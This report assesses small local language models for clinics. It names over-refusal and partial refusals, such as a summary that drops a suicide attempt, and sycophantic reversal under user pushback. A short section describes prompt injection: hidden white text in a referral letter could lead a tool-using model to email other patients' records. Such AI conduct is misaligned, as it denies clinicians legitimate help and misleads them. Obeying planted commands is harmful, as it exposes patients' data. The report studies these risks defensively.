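A high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model handles a crisis well, and refusing is sometimes the wrong response. In Cisco's 2025 test, a model passed if it declined to engage with a harmful request. If someone says they have taken too many paracetamol tablets and asks how many are fatal, a model may reply, "I can't help with that." A grader looking only for prohibited information would pass that reply, even though it doesn't tell the person to get help at once.

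OpenAI's self-harm test of gpt-oss-20b has the same limitation, because it checked replies against a content policy. Twagirayezu and Mitra's emergency conversations test the right ability, but there were too few to support a conclusion. Neither result would justify giving patients a small open model to use without supervision.

A better test would score replies by what they lead the person to do. For an overdose, the model should tell the person to get emergency help immediately. For suicidal thoughts without an immediate injury, it should ask whether the person is in danger now, give a contact that works where they live, and continue the conversation. The grader would need clinical knowledge, because a layperson can prefer a warm, fluent reply that recommends a night's sleep to a blunt one that recommends emergency help.

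Other crises may involve no harmful request for the model to refuse. A person developing psychosis might describe messages hidden in the television news and ask what the latest one means. A model that interprets the message breaks no rule about dangerous information, but it strengthens the delusion. Flatly contradicting the person may end the conversation. A clinician would want the model to acknowledge the fear without confirming the belief, and to encourage the person to contact someone who can help.

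With eating disorders and questions about drugs, the danger of a request often depends on something the user wrote earlier. A request for a low-calorie meal plan is usually ordinary, but it is alarming if the user mentioned 20 messages earlier that they had fainted twice that week. Asking whether alcohol strengthens a sleeping tablet may be a sensible precaution, unless the person has already said that they don't want to wake up.

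Single questions can't test whether a model takes account of an earlier disclosure, and local installations are at a particular disadvantage here. With Ollama's default settings, the laptop's context window holds only about 3,000 words, so after a long conversation the text the model receives may no longer include the message about fainting. Even a model with excellent safety training could then supply the meal plan. Crisis tests on local systems therefore need conversations longer than the context window, with the disclosure near the start.

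Versions of the same model can also differ in how they handle long conversations. In Anthropic's test with real conversations about suicide and other struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered far more often than the older Opus 4.1. Open models may vary just as much between versions, so a good result for Gemma 3 would be weak evidence about Gemma 4.

### False premises

To correct a false premise, a model needs the relevant knowledge and must contradict the user. Exam scores measure only the knowledge, because the model can accept an exam question's description of the patient as true. A model could answer an exam question about serotonin syndrome correctly and still suggest a dose to a user who wrongly says their drugs don't interact.

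Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, is easy to miss in a clinic because the user is often an expert. A tired doctor might ask for a letter confirming that a patient has no drug allergies when her record lists a reaction to penicillin. The instruction is clear, the doctor has authority, and an ordinary refusal test would not detect any harm in writing the letter. The useful response is to point to the entry in the record and ask the doctor about it.

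A model may correct a false premise at first, then give in when the user replies that a pharmacist said it was fine. A single-question test would count the first answer as a success and miss the reversal. A test of this ability should therefore include at least one round of disagreement and record whether the model abandoned a correct answer without new evidence.

A test of whether models object to false premises also needs matched questions in which the premise is true. A model that objects to 45 of 50 false premises looks excellent on those questions alone. But if it also objects to 20 of 50 true premises, 20 of its 65 objections are mistaken, and a doctor who keeps seeing mistaken objections will soon stop reading any of them.

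Current safety rankings do not yet cover this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced an index of 56 models on December 1, lists sycophancy among the risks to be covered later. For now, the index focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns and omits areas where the right response depends on judgment. This makes the scores easier to defend but excludes most of what a doctor would want to know. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, another new public record of safety tests, most prominently features chemical weapons, biological weapons and agents that cheat.

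### Refusing too much

A test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused every message. Artificial Analysis therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusal.

The relative weight a score gives to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can decide which model ranks higher. For example, a cautious model might refuse 95 percent of harmful requests and answer 60 percent of harmless ones, while a more permissive model refuses 85 percent and answers 95 percent.

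| | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| Refusal counts four times as much | 88.0 | 87.0 |

Giving refusal extra weight makes sense for a public service with many unknown users, some of them malicious. In a practice with four doctors, nearly all the alarming questions are legitimate. The doctors ask what dose of a drug is toxic, how a patient might have injured themselves, or which street drugs react badly with methadone. If they ask 100 such questions in a month, the cautious model refuses about 40 and the permissive one about 5. The permissive model is the better choice for the clinic unless patients will also use it.

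The balance is harder to strike for someone using a model alone on a laptop. Refusing to discuss overdoses protects a few people who would misuse the answer, but it fails people who have just overdosed or are looking after a friend who has. If the model won't help, they may also turn to an online forum, where the advice could be worse. A doctor in the same position may paste the patient's details into a hosted chatbot, and the clinic then loses the privacy it bought the workstation to protect.

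Partial refusals are more dangerous in clinical work than outright ones, because an outright refusal at least shows the doctor that something is missing. A model asked to summarize a psychiatric letter might leave out a suicide attempt because the subject resembles material it has learned to avoid, but summarize the rest well. An over-refusal test that counts only outright refusals would miss this. Checking for it means comparing the summary with the letter, specifically the passages about self-harm, abuse and drugs.

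## How well local models perform clinical and advice tasks

Two versions of Meta's small Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, have had some of the best and worst results in clinical tests of local AI. The newer version found a planted fact in hospital letters almost every time, while specialists rated the older version's treatment advice as hazardous more than half the time. They came out only three months apart, so the contrast probably reflects the tasks more than the models.

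### Finding a fact in a letter

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on seven tasks at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, using the hospital's own French-language records. The models ran uncompressed on an internal server and received instructions but no worked examples.

For the easiest task, the researchers took 500 discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words and hid two invented sentences in half of them. One sentence introduced a dinosaur called Jackson, and the other, much later in the letter, stated that Jackson is purple. To give the dinosaur's color, a model had to find both sentences and connect them.

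Recall is the share of the facts present that a model finds, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A high F1 requires both high precision and high recall. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 99.62 percent and a precision of 100 percent, for an F1 of 99.81 percent. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had an F1 of 99.71 percent. Meditron3-Phi4, a medical version of Microsoft's Phi-4, found the color only 61.35 percent of the time, and its F1 was 76.05 percent (the paper's text has 76.15, but its table and the F1 formula give 76.05). The ordinary Phi-4 had an F1 of 92.78 percent, so the medical training made the model worse at reading a medical letter.

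The Lausanne result shows that a small model can find a purple dinosaur in a long French discharge letter, where nothing else resembles it, but not that it would pick the right dose of a drug from several. If one of the four doctors asks for a patient's current dose of a blood thinner, the letter may give the dose on admission, a lower one during a bleed and a third at discharge. The researchers also required models that could take in at least 8,000 tokens. The longest of these letters would not fit in a 4,096-token window.

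### Extracting several kinds of information

The same models did badly at picking out names, dates, phone numbers and other details that identify a patient. The researchers scored this with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The table shows the scores for four of the categories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Names | Dates | Phone numbers | Addresses | Published overall score |
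|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Hospital's fine-tuned RoBERTa model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The overall scores in the last column don't all use the same formula. Phi-4's scores in the seven categories listed in the paper average 0.39, but dividing their sum by eight, the number of categories mentioned in the methods section, gives roughly the published 0.34. The fine-tuned model's seven scores average 0.90, and the published 0.94 matches an average weighted by how often each category occurs. Using simple averages for both models reduces the gap from 0.60 to 0.51, which is still large enough to matter to a clinic.

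RoBERTa is an older type of language model that labels words in a text and can't hold a conversation. The hospital had trained its version on 3,010 of its own annotated documents, which gave the model an advantage on the hospital's text.

Five of the six general models scored zero on names. They can presumably recognize a name, so they seem not to have done the task as instructed. Meditron3 8B, for example, answered "John Doe" for every sample, and the researchers suspect that its safety training discouraged it from repeating real names. They think a few worked examples in the prompt could help considerably. Nahm and colleagues cite a much better result for removing identifiers, but it came from different documents, instructions and scoring. A general model may leave every name in place, so a clinic that wants to strip names from letters before sharing them should use a model trained for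 that job and check its output.

In another task, the models had to find twelve side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 discharge letters. Phi-4 had the best overall score, 0.35. It scored 0.67 for pancreatitis but only 0.11 for neurological complications. Pancreatitis usually appears under its own name, whereas a neurological complication could be numbness, weakness or confusion, and the reader has to judge whether the drug caused it.

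Training on the exact task can close much of this kind of gap. Mansuri and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to label brain bleeds, and it got all four labels right in 85 of 100 reports, compared with 86 for GPT-4o. Both models found all 40 acute bleeds, but judging by their scores, each also reported about seven that weren't there. That is acceptable for finding cases to review if a person confirms the positives.

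The training run took an hour and 39 minutes on one data-center card. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that it would also fit on a 24 GB consumer card, and that labeling and training together cost about $6. But they used GPT-4o to label the 2,000 reports, which meant sending it real reports with identifiers removed. A clinic unwilling to send reports to an outside company would have to label its own examples by hand, which would take about 33 hours at one minute per report.

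### Translating and summarizing

Small models were better at translation than at extracting information. Four clinicians in Lausanne checked English translations of 20 French discharge letters and were satisfied or better on every criterion with Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3 10B and Mistral Small. Llama and Falcon3 each added invented information to one letter. Mistral Small added none, but with only 20 letters its true rate could still be as high as about 17 percent.

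Meditron3-Phi4 did so in 11. The researchers attribute its poor translations to its medical training, after which it cut off its output at about 1,000 tokens. Phi-4 ranked first when they automatically scored how closely each translation matched the meaning of the original, but the clinicians were only neutral about it. A clinic that relied on the automatic score would therefore have picked the wrong model.

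Summarizing matters more to the four doctors, but the evidence on it is weaker. The Lausanne researchers had the models summarize 40 discharge letters and scored the results with ROUGE, which counts how many word sequences a summary shares with a reference text. Llama 3.1 scored highest, at 0.169 out of 1 after a penalty for excessive length. The researchers conclude that all the summaries were poor, but no clinician rated them. ROUGE doesn't count "kidney function worsened" as a match for "creatinine rose", so a low score can come from good paraphrasing as well as from omissions.

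There is little direct evidence on how well models that fit on the workstation write summaries. The Brussels hospital's assistant often writes summaries, but it runs a much larger model, and staff rated very few of its replies.

Rewriting letters for patients went badly. Two clinicians read rewritten versions of 14 letters and were dissatisfied with their readability and very dissatisfied with their tone. On a readability formula, the rewrites scored as no easier to read than the originals, and sometimes harder. The clinicians thought the diagnoses were reasonably accurate, but they rated the treatment plans and patient instructions, which are the parts a patient acts on, below neutral.

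### Sorting patients' messages

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, where a message about chest pain can wait behind 30 requests for repeat prescriptions. *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance* (Yesil, 2026), by a doctor who writes about medical AI, describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether six models could pick out the urgent messages. The models included the hosted GPT-4o and GPT-5 and locally run versions of Meta's Llama 4. Yesil reports that the local models matched the hosted ones.

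Yesil gives no error rates, and for this task the type of error matters more than the total. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are urgent, and one model catches 18 of them while another catches 14. If they do equally well on the rest, their overall accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points, but the second model misses six urgent messages instead of two.

The result also doesn't carry over to small hardware. The smallest Llama 4 model has 109 billion parameters, which take about 55 GB at 4 bits each. That would leave almost no memory for anything else on the clinic's 64 GB Mac.

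*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* notes that medical assistants or care coordinators usually read these messages before a doctor does. A clinic could keep that arrangement and use the model only to change the order in which they read the messages. Staff would still read an urgent message that the model missed, but it might wait longer than it does now because every message the model flags moves ahead of it. The clinic should therefore set a deadline for reading the whole queue.

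### Diagnosis and treatment

The most alarming results come from a test on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, Buhr, Seifen and colleagues (2025) gave three local models the patient history and examination findings, in German, from 30 real cases at a German university hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic. They asked for a diagnosis and treatment in at most 100 words. Three senior specialists rated the models' answers and those of the doctors who had treated the patients, giving 90 ratings for each model and 90 for the doctors as a group.

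| Source of the answer | Ratings of "hazardous" | Average medical adequacy (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49 of 90 (54%) | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 90 (47%) | 3.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 29 of 90 (32%) | 4.0 |
| Treating doctors | 1 of 90 (1%) | 5.6 |

The "hazardous" rating covered anything that could harm the patient directly or indirectly, including by delaying a diagnosis. One patient with chronic sinusitis had almost no symptoms while using a cortisone treatment, and both Llama 3 and Gemma 2 recommended adding antibiotics. A three-year-old girl had suspected enlarged adenoids and fluid behind her eardrums, and her doctor recommended removing the adenoids and inserting drains. Llama 3 recommended speech therapy and removing her tonsils, and Gemma 2 recommended repairing her eardrum. Unnecessary antibiotics are much less harmful than the wrong operation on a child, but each counts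 as one hazardous rating.

The comparison favored the doctors in some ways. The raters worked in the same department and could tell human answers from machine answers at least 97 percent of the time, so any prejudice against AI could have affected their scores. All three raters agreed on hazard for only 63.5 percent of the answers.

Prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain most of the gap, however, because it should have lowered the hosted GPT-4o's ratings too. In a smaller comparison using the same procedure and ten invented cases, GPT-4o received one hazardous rating out of 30, compared with 16 for Llama 3 and seven each for the other two models.

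All three local models date from April to July 2024, so they were more than a year old when the study appeared and are now well over two. The Lausanne models are only slightly newer, with the latest from January 2025, and did no better on this kind of task. Three clinicians rated their diagnoses and treatment plans for ten neurology patients, and no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion.

Newer models do much better in tests of diagnosis. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs entirely on a hospital's own hardware. It questions a second model, which has the patient's history and plays the patient. The agent then requests examination findings, blood tests or scan reports, which software supplies from the real patient's record, and submits one diagnosis.

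The agent was right in 90.0 percent of 551 emergency cases with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3.5 and 90.7 percent with the hosted GPT-5.2. But a hospital had already diagnosed every patient with one of seven common conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, so the test can't measure how often the agent would wrongly diagnose appendicitis in someone with indigestion.

Zhang and colleagues used Nvidia H200 and RTX PRO 6000 cards, with 141 GB and 96 GB of memory. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.5 with only 4 billion parameters, which would fit on the laptop, on the same emergency cases. They also tested it on cases from many specialties, drawn from published case reports.

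| Model | Seven emergency conditions | Cases from many specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 84.0% | 48.2% |
| A model with 27 billion parameters | not tested | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5 in Zhang and colleagues' agent | 90.0% | 72.2% |

The last row comes from a different set of specialty cases and a slightly different setup, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. The tiny model comes within about 6 points of a far larger one on the seven emergency conditions, but trails the larger models by about 19 to 25 points on the wider range of cases. A general practice sees both common and uncommon illnesses, and a small model seems to have learned the common ones well but the uncommon ones badly.

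Models can also be too small for these tasks. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a similar test with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, in which the larger models scored 82 to 88 percent and a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters scored only 51.3 percent.

Specialists didn't judge whether the answers in any of these newer tests were hazardous, so the tests don't show how far the 32 to 54 percent has fallen. The tests also score only the diagnosis, but in the sinusitis case the diagnosis was already known and the error was in the treatment.

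### Knowing when the model is wrong

A model that is right 90 percent of the time is much more useful if the doctor knows which answers to doubt. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent five times on each of 551 cases and measured how similar the five diagnoses were. They were nearly identical in 272 cases, and the agent misdiagnosed only three of those. It misdiagnosed 49 of the other 279, or about one in six.

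The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words were a worse guide to its accuracy than agreement between runs. In one experiment, the researchers removed the simulated patient's history, so the patient made up its symptoms. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6 to 70.2 percent. For pneumonia, the model's probabilities rose even as its accuracy fell. Agreement between runs dropped sharply, as a reliable measure should when accuracy falls.

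Running every case five times takes about five times as much computing, which is slow on a workstation. Qiu and colleagues propose a check that needs less computing. Their software shows the model only the evidence it collected, without its diagnosis or reasoning, and has it rate on a five-point scale whether that evidence is enough to support a diagnosis. In the half of the emergency cases with the highest ratings, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 98.9 percent of the time, as good as with five runs. One of the paper's two lead authors works for the medical device company Mindray.

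The check that needs less computation was less convincing for patients with acute abdominal pain, whose possible conditions resemble one another. The model was right in 96.7 percent of the top half of these cases, compared with 99.0 percent when the check used five runs. For the cases from many specialties, neither method met the researchers' standard, and their procedure sent every case to a doctor. A check of this kind therefore has to pass a test on the clinic's own mix of patients before anyone relies on it.

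Agreement between repeated answers also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the agent repeatedly attributed a patient's high calcium to multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. A doctor who saw five identical answers would be more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

### Advice to people without medical training

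In all of these diagnostic tests, the model received its information from a medical record or from a simulated patient that could draw on one. Someone asking for advice at home has to supply that information themselves. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, tested how much difference this makes.

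Researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o and two open-weight models, Llama 3 70B and Cohere's Command R+.

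| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question.

When the researchers tested the models alone, they pasted in the whole description. Participants had the same description but often typed only part of it. The models tended to suggest several possible conditions, some of them wrong, and participants lacked the knowledge to choose among them. A relevant condition came up in most conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer.

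The chances of success at each of these steps multiply. If, hypothetically, a person has a 70 percent chance of mentioning the important symptom, the model then has a 70 percent chance of naming the right condition, and the person then has a 70 percent chance of picking it out, all three happen only about 34 percent of the time. A result as low as the one in the study can therefore arise even when each step usually succeeds. A more knowledgeable model would help less than one might expect from its exam scores, because it improves only the middle step. A model could improve the first step by asking "which antidepressant, and which cold remedy?"

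The models' own score for the course of action was only 56.3 percent, so people who had followed the model perfectly would still often have chosen the wrong level of urgency. For someone at home, that choice usually matters more than the name of the condition, because a person who goes to the emergency department with the wrong idea of what they have will still see a doctor.

The two open-weight models in the study are much too big for the 16 GB laptop, since Llama 3 70B takes about 35 GB at 4 bits. They are also from 2024, but newer models still misjudge urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. The hosted GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases.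 A model that fits on the laptop is unlikely to be safer than GPT-5.5.

### Choosing tasks by size and language

The better results mostly come from English-language records and from models that are new, large or trained for one job, while the worse ones mostly come from French and German records and from small general models that are now about two years old or more. These studies therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to language. Some local models in the German test occasionally replied in English, which suggests that language caused trouble, but GPT-4o did well in the same study, so at least one model can handle German medical notes. A clinic in Lausanne or Mainz that installs a current model may get much better results than these studies did, or it may see less improvement in its own language than in English.

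On this evidence, the four doctors can reasonably use a model of 8 billion parameters or more to find a stated fact, if it also shows the passage so they can check it. Such a model can also draft a French-to-English translation for someone who reads both languages. A fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model can be as good as a hosted one for a single repetitive labeling job in English. The doctors could also reasonably try summaries, but they would be relying on their own checks because the published evidence is too limited.

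A model of around 27 billion parameters, about the largest that runs comfortably on the workstation, gave the wrong diagnosis in a third of the cases from many specialties. It could still be useful for suggesting conditions the doctor had not considered, since the doctor can easily reject a bad suggestion. It should not choose treatments or write instructions that go to patients without a doctor reading them first.

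Individuals running a small model on a laptop have less use for it than clinics do. It can explain a term in a letter or help them prepare questions for a pharmacist. It should not decide whether a symptom can wait or whether two drugs are safe together, since a pharmacist can look at both packets.

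## Keeping patient data secure on a clinic's own machine

Small models are best at finding a fact in a discharge letter, but they need the whole letter to do it. Running the model locally on the four doctors' workstation does not guarantee that the letter stays private, because a program there could still send it out or a stranger could still connect to the machine.

### How a local runtime becomes reachable

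By default, Ollama accepts requests only at 127.0.0.1, an address every computer uses to reach itself. Three of the four doctors sit at other computers, so eventually someone changes the setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept requests through all of the workstation's network connections. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the German hosting company centron, warns that this change also opens Ollama to the network without a password.

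Once the model accepts connections from the clinic's network, the receptionist's PC can reach it, and so can a patient's phone if the guest Wi-Fi shares that network. Most office routers still block connections from the internet unless someone has configured them to allow it. SentinelLABS's scans found over a hundred thousand machines reachable from the internet, so many owners have allowed such connections.

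Remote-access tools can expose the runtime to other devices without changing that setting. Ollama's documentation gives one-line commands for ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, two services that give a program on a private computer a public web address. A doctor who wants to use the model from home might install one. The tunnel runs on the workstation, so Ollama treats its requests as local, and the setting still reads 127.0.0.1. The documentation also has a sample configuration for a proxy, a program that passes requests on to Ollama. Like the tunnel commands, it doesn't require a password. Trying to connect from a phone, once on the guest Wi-Fi and once on mobile data, is therefore a better check than reading the settings.

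Ollama has no user accounts of its own. Anyone who can connect to it can send prompts, read the clinic's system prompt, delete the model or replace it with another under the same name. They can't retrieve old conversations through Ollama, because the chat program stores those separately.

Patient data can also leave the machine through features that work as intended. Ollama offers hosted models alongside local ones, and choosing a model whose name ends in ":cloud" sends the prompt to a remote server. Ollama states that it does not store or log these prompts, but a clinic that sends patient data without a suitable contract has still disclosed it. Web searches also leave the machine, and their terms may identify a patient. Setting OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1 turns off both the hosted models and Ollama's web search, and is also advisable for individuals running models on a laptop.

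### A serious flaw, and who would have told the clinic

*CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in every version of Ollama before 0.17.1. A GGUF model file states how much data it contains, and Ollama did not check that figure. If the figure was too high, Ollama read past the end of the data into whatever came next in the computer's memory. That could include system prompts, access keys for other services and the conversations of other people using the model at the time. An attacker could then make Ollama upload the result to an outside server. None of this required a password. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

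With the default setting, only programs on the workstation itself could have exploited the flaw. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory from the security company that found the flaw, claims that Ollama accepts connections from all networks by default, but NVD and Ollama's documentation both contradict this. The confusion may come from Docker, which runs programs in isolated compartments called containers. The usual command for running Ollama in a Docker container opens it on all of the computer's addresses.

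According to Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026, and Ollama released the corrected version on February 24. The release notes for that version, 0.17.1, mention web search and better memory use but no security fix, as shown in Repo1's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a page in a US military software repository that reproduces the notes. NVD did not publish its entry until May 4, so for nearly ten weeks after the fix, a clinic that checked both the release notes and the database would have found no sign that the update was urgent.

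If a doctor using a Mac or Windows machine clicked Ollama's "Restart to update" button in February, they got the fix without knowing it. That button was probably the only prompt the clinic would have received. On Linux, someone has to run the installation command again to get the fix.

Public warnings existed from May. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, appeared on the same day as NVD's entry, but a doctor would have had to go looking for it. NHS England's *Respond to an NHS cyber alert* describes a more active system, in which a security unit tells relevant NHS organizations what to do about high-severity threats and requires them to record their response. It is unclear whether that unit sent an alert about Ollama, and a private practice may not receive its alerts. A company that sells patient-record software can phone its customers,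 but Ollama is free to download, and its makers have no reason to know that the clinic exists. Probably nobody would have told the clinic about the flaw unless it had paid a contractor to watch for such problems.

According to the notes for version 0.17.4, version 0.17.1 will not update itself to 0.17.4, so a clinic that installed the fix promptly and relied on automatic updates could have been stuck on 0.17.1 for months.

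The updater had a worse fault on Windows. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, warned on April 29 that Ollama for Windows did not check whether an update came from Ollama before running it. The team confirmed the fault in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 and got no details from the maintainers. To exploit it, an attacker would have had to control the response to Ollama's update request. Hartmann warns about hotel Wi-Fi, but Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* reports that someone intercepting the traffic would also need a forged certificate, which makes that attack much harder.

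The researcher who found the updater fault advised users to switch off automatic downloads. So in early May, a Windows clinic needed a recent version to close the memory leak but also had to turn off the feature that would have delivered it. Version 0.23.3 repaired the updater, a change listed in the release notes as "harden update flows". A practice with no IT department would have been very unlikely to work this out.

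A clinic can't rely on release notes to identify urgent updates, and installing every update is a lot of work. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists five numbered versions between October 29 and November 21, and any of them could change the model's answers enough to require new tests. A reasonable compromise is to update on a fixed day each month and search the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) weekly for the runtime's name. This schedule would have closed the memory leak by late March.

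### Chats and logs as health records

A doctor who pastes a referral letter into a chat window creates a second copy of it outside the record system. The chat program keeps the conversation, often under an automatic title such as "HIV medication in pregnancy" that anyone at the workstation can read. Some programs also write prompts to a log, and the nightly backup copies everything to another disk.

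Patient record systems usually log who opened each file. A chat history under a shared login doesn't show which doctor read about a patient's pregnancy, or whether the receptionist did. Separate accounts and an encrypted disk solve most of this. For someone running a model on their own laptop, encryption and a screen lock probably matter more than any setting in the runtime, because a thief or a relative is more likely to read the chats than a hacker is.

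The clinic should also delete old chats. A 30-day limit achieves little if backups keep the chats for a year, so backups need the same limit or have to exclude the chats. But if a patient is harmed six weeks after a chat misled the doctor, that chat will already have been deleted. The clinic can therefore copy any answer that influenced a decision into the patient's record and let the rest expire.

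### Instructions hidden in documents

Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows a command planted in the text it reads. A referral letter can contain a command in white text on a white page, which the doctor won't see but the software will read.

If the model can only write text on a screen, the worst outcome is a misleading summary, which is still serious if, for example, it leaves out an allergy. Tools add to the possible damage. A model that can search the records and send email could follow a planted instruction to look up other patients and email their details to a stranger.

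A line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore such commands is weak protection, because small models such as gpt-oss-20b don't follow written rules reliably. Limits in the surrounding program are stronger, because that program carries out the model's actions. It can give the model read-only access to the open patient file and no access to email or the web. If the model has to change a record, a doctor should first see exactly what it will write.

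These limits are easy to undo. Between February and May 2026, Ollama added ways to connect the agent program OpenClaw to web search, WhatsApp and Telegram. If a clinic sets up all three, a planted command could use any of them to send patient data outside the clinic.

### The Bonn deployment

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete public account of a secured local system. The team built the system at University Hospital Bonn in Germany, assuming that an attacker might already have broken into some part of it. It runs on one server with eight 80 GB data-center graphics cards. During the pilot, it used a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

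The software runs in containers on separate networks. Staff connect to a gateway that accepts traffic only from the hospital's internal network. The chat page and the model sit behind the gateway on a shared network with no route to the internet. An optional third network allows a few outgoing connections, such as one for checking passwords against the staff directory, each limited to addresses fixed in advance. The server's firewall also enforces these limits. Any code hidden in the model file to send patient data out would have had nowhere to send it. Bonn runs vLLM, so the Ollama flaw did not affect it, but the same barrier would have blocked the upload to an outside server.

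Automated tests try to reach public addresses from inside the containers, compare the firewall's rules with the intended ones, and check who can get in and whether connections are encrypted. They also check that the containers shut down if a forbidden route out opens up. The system passed every test, and the monitoring detected no breach during the pilot. The team wrote the tests itself, so they cover only the failures it thought of, but it can rerun them after each update.

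Five parties had to agree before launch. The board of directors provided the money and the formal basis. The data protection officer required an assessment of where data flows and a 30-day limit on stored chats. The information security officer wanted a live audit and a document describing the software and its protections. The works council, which represents employees, insisted that use stay voluntary and that nobody monitor staff through usage statistics. The compliance department, which classed the hospital as a deployer under the EU AI Act, required every user to take a course on AI. Staff can't log in until they complete it.

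For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, could use ten ready-made prompts in their daily work. Afterward they reported any critical errors, meaning false statements, inventions or omissions that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected.

| Task | Users | Users who reported a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a conclusion from the findings | 16 | 3 |
| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 2 |
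| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 |
| Putting a CT report into a standard structure | 5 | 1 |
| Fixing grammar | 13 | 0 |
| Recommendations from guidelines | 10 | 0 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 0 |
| Writing an email | 5 | 0 |
| Translating | 2 | 0 |

Users reported no critical errors in six of the ten tasks. Drafting conclusions produced the most, affecting three users, two of whom saw several. The share of users affected was one in five, the same as for structuring CT reports.

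Nowak and colleagues conclude that working from a source text is safer than generating something new. Their figures only partly support this, because correcting and restructuring reports both start from a source text and both led to critical errors. One user saw several such errors while correcting reports, although according to a caption in the paper, this happened only with conclusions.

The zeros are also weak evidence, because if none of seven users reports an error, the true share who would encounter one could still be as high as 41 percent. The table counts people, not replies, so it doesn't show what share of replies contained errors. Like the staff ratings in Brussels, it also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Translation got the highest quality rating, 9.5 out of 10, but only two people rated it.

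Users also estimated that the system saved them a median of 3.5 minutes on diagnosis codes, though they said that checking its suggestions was hardly quicker than looking up the codes by hand. Replies began after about three seconds and arrived at roughly 25 tokens per second, and users rated the system's stability a median of 10 out of 10. It is now a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees, a more varied group than the 22 who tested it.

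### What four doctors can copy

One workstation with a smaller model can probably handle requests from four doctors, so the clinic doesn't need Bonn's server. In the busiest hour of the pilot, the radiologists sent 40 requests and never had more than two running at once.

Nowak and colleagues have published Bonn's software, with configurations for smaller models on a single consumer graphics card, but it depends on Docker and the Linux firewall, which makes it harder to reuse. According to Ollama's documentation, Docker on a Mac can't use the graphics processor, so the model would run very slowly on the 64 GB Mac. A Linux PC with a 24 GB card would suit the software better, but this clinic would still need a contractor who understands container networks to install it.

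Much of the protection doesn't require the package at all.

| Bonn's measure | A version for four doctors |
|---|---|
| Gateway with staff logins | A chat program with a password for each doctor, on the same machine as the runtime, which stays at 127.0.0.1 |
| No route to the internet | A firewall rule that blocks the workstation's outgoing traffic except to the record system, lifted for monthly updates |
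| Automated isolation tests | After each change, try to open a website from the workstation and to reach the runtime from a phone |
| 30-day limit on chats | The same limit, applied to backups as well |
| Compulsory course | An hour with real examples of errors before anyone gets a password |

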